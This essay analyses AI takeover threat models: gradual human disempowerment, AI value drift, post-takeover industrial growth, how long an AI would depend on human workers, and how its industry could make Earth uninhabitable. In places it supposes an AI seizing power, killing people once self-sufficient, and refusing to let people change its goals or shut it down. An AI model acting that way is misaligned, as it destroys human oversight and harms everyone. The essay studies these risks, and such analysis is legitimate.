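*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their power even if no AI ever tried to seize control. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does each one better, until people can no longer take the tasks back. Billions of people might still be alive by then, so a helpful change in the AI's goals could benefit them even if it came decades later.

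### Why institutions would stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI could do all the work, the dependence would disappear, and deliberate control would probably weaken with it.

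Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what those workers want to buy. Companies that replaced their workers with cheaper AI would outcompete the rest, so even employers who preferred people would have to do the same. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, made this point in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will one day look as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

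States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Duvenaud, this is why Western governments have treated their citizens so well for the last two or three centuries. Unemployed citizens who lived on state payments would have plenty of time to campaign for more money, and a government might restrict their freedom in order to keep the peace. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares such a state to oil states, whose income doesn't depend on their citizens' work. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf states suggest a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably on the government's money but have little say in what it does.

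Cultures that harm their members also tend to die out, because the groups that hold them shrink or lose to other groups. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. If AIs did all the work and produced most of the culture, a society could adopt ideas that harmed people without becoming poorer or weaker.

Each of these losses makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation. The process could start while people still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, predicts that people will at first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, not with AIs alone. If these teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less well, important work could come to reflect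 those values less while people are still doing part of it.

### Why people might not recover

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In the absolute kind, they can no longer get what they need to live, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

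Duvenaud thinks people could first enjoy a long and comfortable period, living in luxury apartments as nearly everything gets cheaper and the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land or energy becomes scarce. By then, an acre that supports between 10 and 100 people could instead run simulations of millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might consider the residents selfish for keeping it. A rising property tax could be enough to force them out without anyone attacking them.

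Today, someone who loses all their savings can start again by working. Once human labour has no value, people who lose their property have nothing left to trade. A strike would put no pressure on anyone, and a robot army would have no human soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A change in the AIs' goals could still restore human influence, but people would have no power to cause that change.

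Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who expects humanity to give up control between 2030 and 2040 and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These dates allow at most 20 years between the two events. If helpful changes came once a century on average, the chance of at least one in that time would be 18%. Duvenaud's comfortable period might last much longer, but according to a summary of the interview by Wilbin, Duvenaud sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Duvenaud thinks the most likely path begins gradually and ends in a faster takeover.

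### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to stage a coup, doubts that all of humanity could lose power if AIs did what their owners wanted. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages vanished, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. AIs could invest the money for them, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned for themselves. People would also have years to notice the problem and could ask honest, highly capable AIs how to solve it. Davidson agrees that wealth and power might become extremely concentrated, but he cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control too. He guesses that all of humanity losing power in this way is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

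Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that ownership is secure only while a state enforces it, and that someone can keep formal authority without real control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Culture also shapes what people want, so property owners might come to approve of handing control to AIs. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a hundred years and their AIs then do as they please.

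Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with kings. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded rather than losing their powers gradually and peacefully, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this could happen to them. By analogy, AIs might take some countries by force, and the others would then surrender.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include many kinds of feedback that speed up the loss of power but none that slow it down, as if people would not organise against their own decline. Resistance could split the process into different paths or reverse it. But it would be most effective early, while the economy still needed human work. Late resistance could turn a peaceful loss of power into an open fight, with deaths like those expected in a sudden takeover.

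Davidson makes a good case that some people would keep power as long as AIs remained loyal to them. That would not be an AI takeover, and help for everyone else would depend on those few people changing their minds. This argument is much weaker if the AIs' goals differ from their owners', and Davidson accepts that competition could push people into relying on such AIs anyway.

### How long people could survive

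People without power survive only as long as the AIs tolerate them. Suppose that they face a 1% chance of extinction each year. Their chance of surviving a century is then:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The table compares this with lower and higher risks. The last column assumes one helpful change per century on average.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving a century | Chance that a helpful change comes before extinction |
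|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 9% |

In the middle row, within a century, a helpful change comes first in 43% of cases and extinction comes first in another 43%. In the remaining 14%, people are still alive after a century, but no helpful change has happened.

The yearly risk would probably not be constant. If Duvenaud is right about a comfortable period, it might stay close to zero for 30 years and then rise to 10% a year as land ran short. The chance of help arriving in time would then be about a third, mostly from the safe early years. The risk is also unknown. If it is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, the average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is 57%, compared with 37% if the risk were known to be 1% a year.

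These figures are about humanity as a whole. Most of the people who lost power would die of old age within a century, so a late change would mainly help their descendants, and there might not be many of them. Duvenaud expects that a state supporting everyone with a basic income would probably have to limit births, because each child would be another person to support and would never do paid work.

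The lack of a single ruler in this scenario might also matter. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a forest next to a growing city. If the city has a single government that likes monkeys, it can protect the forest. Without one, each newcomer has a reason to clear a little more of the forest, even if most residents would be sorry to see it go. The same could happen to human land if only some of the competing AIs changed their goals in ways that helped humans. Duvenaud therefore thinks that good outcomes need strong global coordination, and that people have to help set it up before they lose their influence.

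### Drift as the cause of the loss

Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, has described a scenario in which people lose power because AIs' goals drift. AI and robots go from producing 10% of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their work is no longer worth much, and they hand over real control while keeping their official titles. At first, almost all the AIs are content to work for them, although their values differ slightly from human ones. The AIs' values then drift, partly through competition and partly through their own changing culture. Eventually, the AIs decide that they would be better off following different rules. Barnett thinks all this could happen within years or decades, since AI speeds up change in general. Barnett considers the scenario somewhat likely, but less likely than not, because the AIs are not deceiving anyone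 and people could ask them for a warning.

One reader asked why AIs that were still loyal would let this happen, since they would know that people didn't want their goals to drift and would look for changes and correct them. This self-correction works best for an AI that aims to do what people would approve of after careful thought. An AI that merely has similar values to theirs might not notice a small shift, or might not mind it. Barnett replied that human societies don't prevent their own values from drifting either, and that people might create large numbers of new AIs for particular jobs without considering the long-term effects. The reader answered that societies fail at this largely because they respect people's rights and can't control everything their members hear, and that neither limit applies as strongly to AIs. Both agreed that intense competition could lead AIs or their owners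 to neglect such checks.

If the AIs' goals drifted fast, people would be more likely to lose power early, but a later change would also be more likely to help them. Suppose that the AIs start out favouring people, and that each change of goals has a 10% chance of producing goals that favour people, whatever the goals were before. Suppose also that the yearly risk of extinction is 1% when the AIs do not favour people and zero when they do.

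| Average time between goal changes | Average time until the AIs stop favouring people | Chance that they favour people again before extinction | Average time until extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 91% | 112 years |
| 10 years | 11 years | 50% | 122 years |
| 100 years | 111 years | 9% | 222 years |

Fast drift makes a rescue much more likely, but humanity dies out sooner because each rescue is also shorter. Once the AIs have stopped favouring people, extinction takes 111 years on average in all three rows, and the rows differ only in how long the first good period lasts. People who start out with friendly AIs are therefore better off if goals change slowly. Fast drift would help them only if the AIs later learned to secure their goals, during a period when they favoured people again. If the AIs had learned this at the start, people would never have lost power.

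### What a late change could return to living people

To help people, a change in the AI's goals would have to lead it to restore more than their safety. The AI could return some of what they had lost within days, but other losses would take a generation to reverse.

Energy would be the easiest resource to return to humans. People now use about 20 terawatts, roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and an AI that controlled the power grid could redirect that much quickly. Land would take longer. The AI could hand over any land it had left untouched, but it would have to remove the machines from the rest and make it fit for farming. The amount of untouched land would depend on how fast the AI's industry had grown.

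The AI could restore people's legal rights, such as the rights to own property and vote, with a single order. But these rights would have little effect unless the AIs running the courts, police and companies respected them. If a few of those AIs kept their old goals, people might legally own land but be unable to stop anyone from building on it.

The ability to govern would be the hardest thing to restore. After fifty years, hardly anyone alive would have run a ministry, a hospital or a power station, and the laws and machines might have become too complicated for people to understand. An AI could teach people and simplify its systems, but this might take twenty or thirty years. In the table's middle row, the AIs favour people for only about 11 years at a time, which is long enough to return land and energy but not to train a generation to manage them.

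An AI that became kinder might also choose not to return much to humans. If it came to care about all minds, it could conclude that using an acre of land to run millions of happy digital minds does more good than using it to support a few dozen people. Its new goals would be better under some moral views, but they would not help humans.

Even an AI that returned everything else might keep the final say, perhaps because it thought people would make poor decisions. People would be safe and well off, but still disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki include in human influence the practical ability to challenge decisions and to revise the arrangements that govern AI. To restore that influence, the AI would have to let people change its goals or switch it off, and do so before its goals drifted again.

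## Automated industry that doubles about every year

How long people have before an AI's factories reach their land depends on how fast those factories multiply. Physical output now takes a few decades to double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that it could double about once a year if robots and AI did all the work. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder assumes that companies and countries still own the machines, but the machines could multiply just as fast under an AI that had taken over.

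### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The column for carmaking, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of steel, plastic and electricity go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945, he used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed US tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

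The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it uses all its output to make more of itself. A toy economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 100 identical machines, and each can do one of two jobs:

- make 10 tonnes of steel a year, or
- build one new machine a year, using 2.5 tonnes of steel.

A tenth of the machines wear out each year. If 20 machines make steel, they produce 200 tonnes, exactly what the other 80 need to build 80 new machines. The economy gains 80 machines a year and loses 10, so it grows at a rate of 70% a year. If new machines start working immediately, the total number of machines doubles in ln(2)/0.7 ≈ 1 year. Dividing the machines any other way slows growth.

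| Machines making steel | Machines building machines | New machines a year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 40, because steel runs short | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 70% | 1.0 year |
| 50 | 50 | 50, with steel left over | 40% | 1.7 years |

Von Neumann's maximum growth rate, g, is the highest rate at which all industries can grow together. At that rate, the following holds for each good:

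output = amount used up in production + replacements for wear + g × stock in use

For the machines in the example, the equation is 80 = 0 + 10 + 0.7 × 100. A computer solves hundreds of such equations at once for the US economy.

The example also shows why human labour limits growth today. If every machine needed an operator and the number of operators hardly rose, most of the 70 extra machines would sit unused, so nobody would build them. Binder notes that the US economy consumes about four fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest far more of its output.

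### The result for the US economy

Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out the calculation in detail. It keeps 2017 production methods, except that robots and computers replace the workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If it replaced labor paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The table shows how long output takes to double. Each row adds one item to the rows above it.

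| What the calculation includes | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment running day and night, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

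An AI with no interest in people could leave out the last row, so a doubling time of 1.2 to 1.5 years is a better guide to what might follow a takeover. The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing power, the figure in the second row would rise only to 2.1 years or 1.5 years.

Metals would not slow growth much either. In an economy five times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.25% copper, half of today's average, and would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

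Oil is a more serious limit. About half of the recoverable oil is already gone, and the rest could not support an economy five times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on nuclear power would double in 1.4 years, and one that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years for today's energy mix. These figures assume day-and-night operation, the costs projected for 2030 and no construction delays. One reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed. At today's production costs, Binder expects the doubling time without fossil fuels to be closer to two years than one. An AI that did not care about global warming could burn coal and grow faster.

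### The first years are slower

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such rapid growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long this change would take if people kept consuming at least as much as they do now.

The output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity would take longest, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. If the economy reinvested half its output and new equipment took half a year to come into use, electricity production would double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Even with full reinvestment, it could not double within the first two years.

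Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save at most a few months. Most of the surplus is housing, which is little use for building factories, and most other equipment produces things that people need. A ruling AI that stopped supplying people could take over that equipment too, but the model does not include this case.

### Faster methods that already exist

Companies chose today's production methods for a world where labour is expensive and equipment lasts for decades. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy could double in four to eight months if companies chose differently among current and past methods.

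The most certain gain would come from dropping everything that serves human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Cheap labour would also make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, and machinery limits growth when robots are cheap. Equipment could also be lighter and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its life. Binder is less sure how much lighter and less durable engineers could make equipment.

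Construction delays limit the benefit of better methods. If new equipment takes L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × exp(−gL)

Here, a is the growth rate without any delay. If a is 0.7 and the delay is half a year, g is about 0.54 and the economy doubles in 1.3 years. Machines ten times as productive would raise a to 7, but g would rise only about fourfold, to about 2.3, and the economy would double in nearly four months.

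One reader with a plan for a self-copying machine shop suggested making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The reader roughly estimated that an economy at one fifth of normal size would double every five weeks. That economy would later have to build full-sized factories.

### Energy payback time

Energy also limits growth. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as building it used. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. A hundred of these panels produce enough energy each day to build ten more. If all their energy goes into new panels, their number grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. In general, the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69 times the payback time.

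Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder has sketched a panel that would last only one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers spread over fields, that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams. The whole system, including iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

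The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. Once Binder includes them, along with construction and transport delays, the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month, depending on the design.

Much of this is speculative. The light-absorbing layers would be perovskites, which nobody yet uses at this scale in the kind of cell the design requires. A catalyst in the batteries would have to work for a year but has lasted only a few hundred hours in tests. Binder estimated the size of the factories with an AI model and assumed that robots could finish most of them in two to three weeks. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium once its output reached about five times the power humanity uses now, and would then need other sources or materials.

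Energy is also only one possible bottleneck. In a version of the model that uses existing methods but drops everything that serves human workers, free energy would only shorten the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder did not work out how fast an AI could multiply robots, vehicles and chips with advanced technology, and says their production might be harder to speed up. A doubling time of ten days is therefore a limit for the energy supply, not a forecast for the whole economy.

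The next table shows how much the doubling time matters for a late change in the AI's goals. It gives how long industry takes to grow a hundredfold, at which point panels of Binder's design would cover about a third of all land. As before, helpful changes come once a century on average.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold | Chance of a helpful change by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13 years | 12% |
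| 1 year | 6.6 years | 6% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 3% |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 0.6% |
| 10 days | 66 days | 0.2% |

The slow start would add roughly three to five years in the first two rows, but the chance of help would stay below one in six.

### How fast robot production grows now

Binder's yearly doubling agrees with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Actual robot production grows more slowly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found an average doubling time of about three years, with large differences between types of robot.

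| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is unreliable because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

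If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited. In comparable cases, such as tank production in the Second World War, yearly growth factors rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times their earlier level. A similar jump would cut the doubling time of the established types to between 10 and 16 months, close to Binder's figure for the whole economy.

The main limit on humanoid production would be precision reducers, the gears that turn the fast, weak motion of a motor into the slow, strong motion of a joint. The world makes about three million a year of the type used in load-bearing joints, and each humanoid needs six. Existing factories could supply enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as are built now. Manufacturers could expand, since reducers are much easier to make than chips, but a new robot factory takes six to nine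 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. An AI that used its robots to build more robots could expand production faster after the first few waves.

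### Economists' objections

Most economists expect far less growth from AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against growth accelerating roughly tenfold, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation.

The bottleneck argument is that the tasks machines cannot do hold back all the others. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. When their model extends past trends into the future, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

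Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can take over the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon automation will be complete. Trammell and Korinek, also economists, find that growth would rise dramatically once machines could make more machines without human labour. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

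Binder also answers several other objections:

- Haircuts and childcare may become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but this doesn't stop factories from multiplying.
- New ideas may be getting harder to find, but the calculation doesn't need any.
- Companies may take years to adopt AI, but this only delays the growth.
- A government may ban robot factories, but others would allow them and become much richer.

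A takeover would remove some of these obstacles, because the AI would have no regulators and would not need customers. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so many goods, another reader compared it to building automated factories on a planet inhabited by unimportant animals, where the factories can keep doubling whether or not the animals want the products.

But Binder's reply about the remaining tasks would be weaker after a takeover, because it relies on a large reserve of human workers. An AI that killed most people would lose that reserve.

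Chips are the most serious remaining bottleneck. One reader thought they might limit growth after the first few doublings, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder doubted this because chips would be a small part of the equipment, but had not studied the question in detail. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that the world gets only about 65 new EUV machines a year. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one.

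Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely one is. The objection also applies after a takeover, since a ruling AI might not want to expand at full speed.

### How long an AI would need human workers

Rapid growth would eventually threaten people, but at first the AI would depend on them. In Collier's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI self-sufficient once it can keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such an AI would still have the mines, factories and robots to repair and copy itself.

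An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would probably destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips that run AI last only about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them exists only in engineers' minds. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would have failed after three years, and the power would probably go out long before that.

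The figures on robots allow a rough estimate of how long this dependence would last. Suppose the AI has to replace 40 to 100 million workers, which is a guess, to keep its mines, power plants, factories and transport running. In Binder's model, a robot that works around the clock replaces about four people, so the AI would need 10 to 25 million robots. Suppose also that production starts at 200,000 humanoids a year, as in the scenario by Denain and Rivière, and grows at a steady rate.

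| Yearly production after three years | Time to make 10 million robots | Time to make 25 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 7.5 million | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |

The AI would therefore need human workers for about three to six years after robots became capable enough. Binder's model gives a similar result, with about 20 million robots after four years. This period could be shorter if robots built other robots, or longer if chip factories still needed human technicians.

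Some or all of these years might pass before the takeover. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people two and a half years after it takes over, when it has a large robot economy. An AI that seized power before there were many robots would have to keep people working for longer.

During that time, the AI would need more than a few specialists. Denain and Rivière estimate that 80,000 to 160,000 people could build and run enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year, but those factories would depend on millions of others who make parts, generate power and grow food. A strike could hurt the AI, so people would have some bargaining power. But the AI could still kill people in places that supplied nothing it needed.

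The AI's goals might also be easiest to change during these years. At one helpful change per century, the chance of help within four years is only 4%. If goals changed once every two years at first, as in the earlier example of an AI that has not yet secured its goals, and a tenth of the changes helped people, the chance would be 18%.

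## When Earth would stop supporting people

Once an AI no longer needed human workers, its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable even if it never attacked anyone. It could take over farmland, give off more heat than people can bear, or block the Sun. If it expanded as fast as possible and ignored human needs, it might cover all land within about twelve years of reaching full speed, and much of the surface could become lethally hot around the same time. These dates are rough because they come from simple arithmetic with published figures.

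### Land for food

The thin plastic panels in Binder's design would deliver about 40 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night at a sunny site. On all the world's land, they would produce about 6,000 terawatts (TW). Binder starts from 18 TW, roughly what humanity uses now, so full coverage takes 8.4 doublings:

18 TW × 2^8.4 ≈ 6,000 TW

This would take about 12 years if the power supply doubled every 1.44 years, which is Binder's figure for a solar-powered economy with present-day methods and nothing that serves human workers. It would take about four and a half months if the supply doubled every 16 days, Binder's limit for panels with batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines. The slow start would add three to five years in both cases.

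People might not see the danger coming, because half of the land would still be free one doubling before it was all in use, and three quarters would be free two doublings before.

A shortage of copper could slow this down. By Binder's figures, covering all the land with panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Known resources are about 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for 28% of the land, though Binder expects copper to run short only after panels cover most of it. To go further, the AI would have to find more copper or replace it, for example with aluminium.

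People need little land to survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. But crops capture only a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on them. A wheat field that yields 3.5 tonnes per hectare each year, close to the world average, supplies about 0.16 watts of food energy per square metre if a kilogram of wheat contains 14 megajoules. At that rate, one person needs about 640 square metres, and eight billion people need about 5 million square kilometres, or 3.5% of all land. This is in line with Duvenaud's lower figure of ten people per acre, or 400 square metres each. The wheat estimate leaves out spoiled food, seed for the next crop and every nutritional need except energy.

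Cropland now covers about a tenth of all land, and people could survive on a third of that cropland if they ate only plants. When hunger begins depends on which land the AI takes first. If it took cropland first, people would run short of food once panels covered about 7% of all land, after 4.5 doublings or 6.5 years. If it left the best fields until last, hunger would begin less than a month before panels covered all land. Deserts get more sunlight, but the AI might start with farmland because it is flat and close to existing roads and power lines.

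Hunger could also start while every field was still intact, because modern farms need fertiliser, fuel and machines, and the AI might want the factories that make them for its own use. If yields fell to a third of their present level, people would need all of today's cropland to feed themselves.

An AI willing to help could feed people without any farmland. Even if turning electricity into food wasted nine tenths of the energy, feeding everyone would take 8 TW, or 0.13% of the output of a fully covered Earth.

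### Heat from industry

The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface and radiates the same amount back into space. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's industrial heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

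The amount of extra heat depends heavily on the energy source. All the energy from fusion, fission and power beamed down from space adds heat, because it would otherwise have stayed in atoms or missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover.

If the ground reflects 20% of the sunlight that reaches it and panels reflect 5%, covering all land with panels would add about 9 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. Fusion plants supplying the same 6,000 TW would add about 29 watts per square metre if they turned 40% of their heat into electricity. So an AI limited to panels on land would run out of land before industrial heat became the main danger. Heat would matter more if the AI used fusion or power from space. Binder considers fusion speculative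 and expects large nuclear plants to take a long time to build, so growth powered by fusion might be slower.

Ten doublings from 20 TW give about 20,000 TW, or 40 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the resulting warming is equivalent to:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/240)^¼ − 1]

Q is the industrial heat in watts per square metre, and 288 is the Earth's present average temperature in kelvins (15 °C). The formula contains a fourth root because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. For Q = 40, the warming is about 11 °C.

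The true figure would probably be higher. When Balbi and Lingam applied their formula to 1.2 watts per square metre, they got 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also leaves out feedbacks, such as the heat trapped by extra water vapour in warmer air. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) estimates that an extra 12 to 16 watts per square metre would warm the planet by 16 to 24 °C, and the polar regions by much more. If industrial heat had the same effect, about eight doublings would be enough to warm the planet by 12 °C.

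An AI could reach such temperatures with much less power by burning fossil fuels. Having 8 to 16 times as much carbon dioxide in the air would produce the same 12 to 16 watts. Binder's figures include at least 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon in coal, oil and gas. If half of that carbon stayed in the air, it would be roughly enough for the eightfold increase.

### How much heat people can survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works less well in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity as the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporating into the surrounding air. When this nears skin temperature, about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats.

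Balbi and Lingam cite a 2010 proposal by Sherwood and Huber that average warming of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Another study they cite found that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. By the simple formula, 6 °C takes nine doublings and 12 °C takes ten.

Warming of 12 °C would not necessarily kill everyone. Some people could live near the poles, on high mountains or in cooled buildings, as long as they had food and power. The oceans would delay the warming. If the top 100 metres of the sea absorbed all of an extra 40 watts per square metre, they would warm by about 4 °C a year. Land would heat faster, and places near large power plants faster still.

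More efficient machines would hardly change the dates. If industry produced half as much heat for the same output, Earth would reach any given temperature one doubling later, a delay of 1.44 years. The growth rate matters far more. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era, and at that rate ten doublings would take about 350 years.

### The runaway greenhouse

At a high enough temperature, the climate could become unstable. Warmer seas release more water vapour, which traps more heat. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) reports that an atmosphere saturated with water vapour can radiate only about 282 watts per square metre into space, however hot the surface becomes. If the planet keeps absorbing more than that, it goes on warming until the oceans have evaporated,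 a process called a runaway greenhouse.

Dry regions in the subtropics let more heat escape than saturated air would, which is why Leconte and colleagues found a higher threshold with their three-dimensional model than earlier studies had with simpler ones. In their simulations, the climate becomes unstable when average sunlight rises from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre.

Climate models disagree about the threshold. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) cites a study by Wolf and Toon in which the climate stays stable until sunlight is at least 21% stronger than today. In *Gen-EBM* (2026), a simpler climate model, the Earth stays temperate at 0.93 times its present distance from the Sun but not at 0.92. The table converts these thresholds into industrial heat, assuming that the Earth absorbs 70% of any extra sunlight and that a watt of industrial heat has the same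 effect as a watt of absorbed sunlight.

| Climate model | Sunlight at the threshold, compared with today | Equivalent industrial heat, in watts per square metre | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leconte and colleagues | 10% more | 24 | 9.2 |
| *Gen-EBM* | 16–18% more | 37–43 | 9.9–10.1 |
| Wolf and Toon | at least 21% more | at least 50 | at least 10.3 |

The models differ by a factor of two in the heat required, which is only about one doubling, or a year and a half at Binder's pace.

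People on land would die well before the oceans evaporated. Leconte and colleagues found that temperatures on the continents can reach about 100 °C just before the runaway greenhouse effect begins, while evaporation keeps the sea surface much cooler.

The Earth might also lose its water to space without a runaway greenhouse. In this "moist greenhouse", water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) reports estimates that this would begin at average surface temperatures of 59 to 77 °C, though Leconte and colleagues found too little water in the upper atmosphere for it to happen. The water loss would be fast only on a geological timescale, and people without shelter would already be dead at these temperatures.

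### Would an AI boil the oceans?

Discussions of AI takeover often mention boiling oceans. Taken literally, the phrase is misleading about timing, because the oceans contain so much water.

Suppose industrial heat equals all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 120,000 TW. This takes 12.6 doublings from 20 TW, or 18 years at Binder's pace. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water with an average temperature of about 4 °C. Heating all of it to 100 °C takes:

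1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 4,000 J/(kg·°C) × 96 °C ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules

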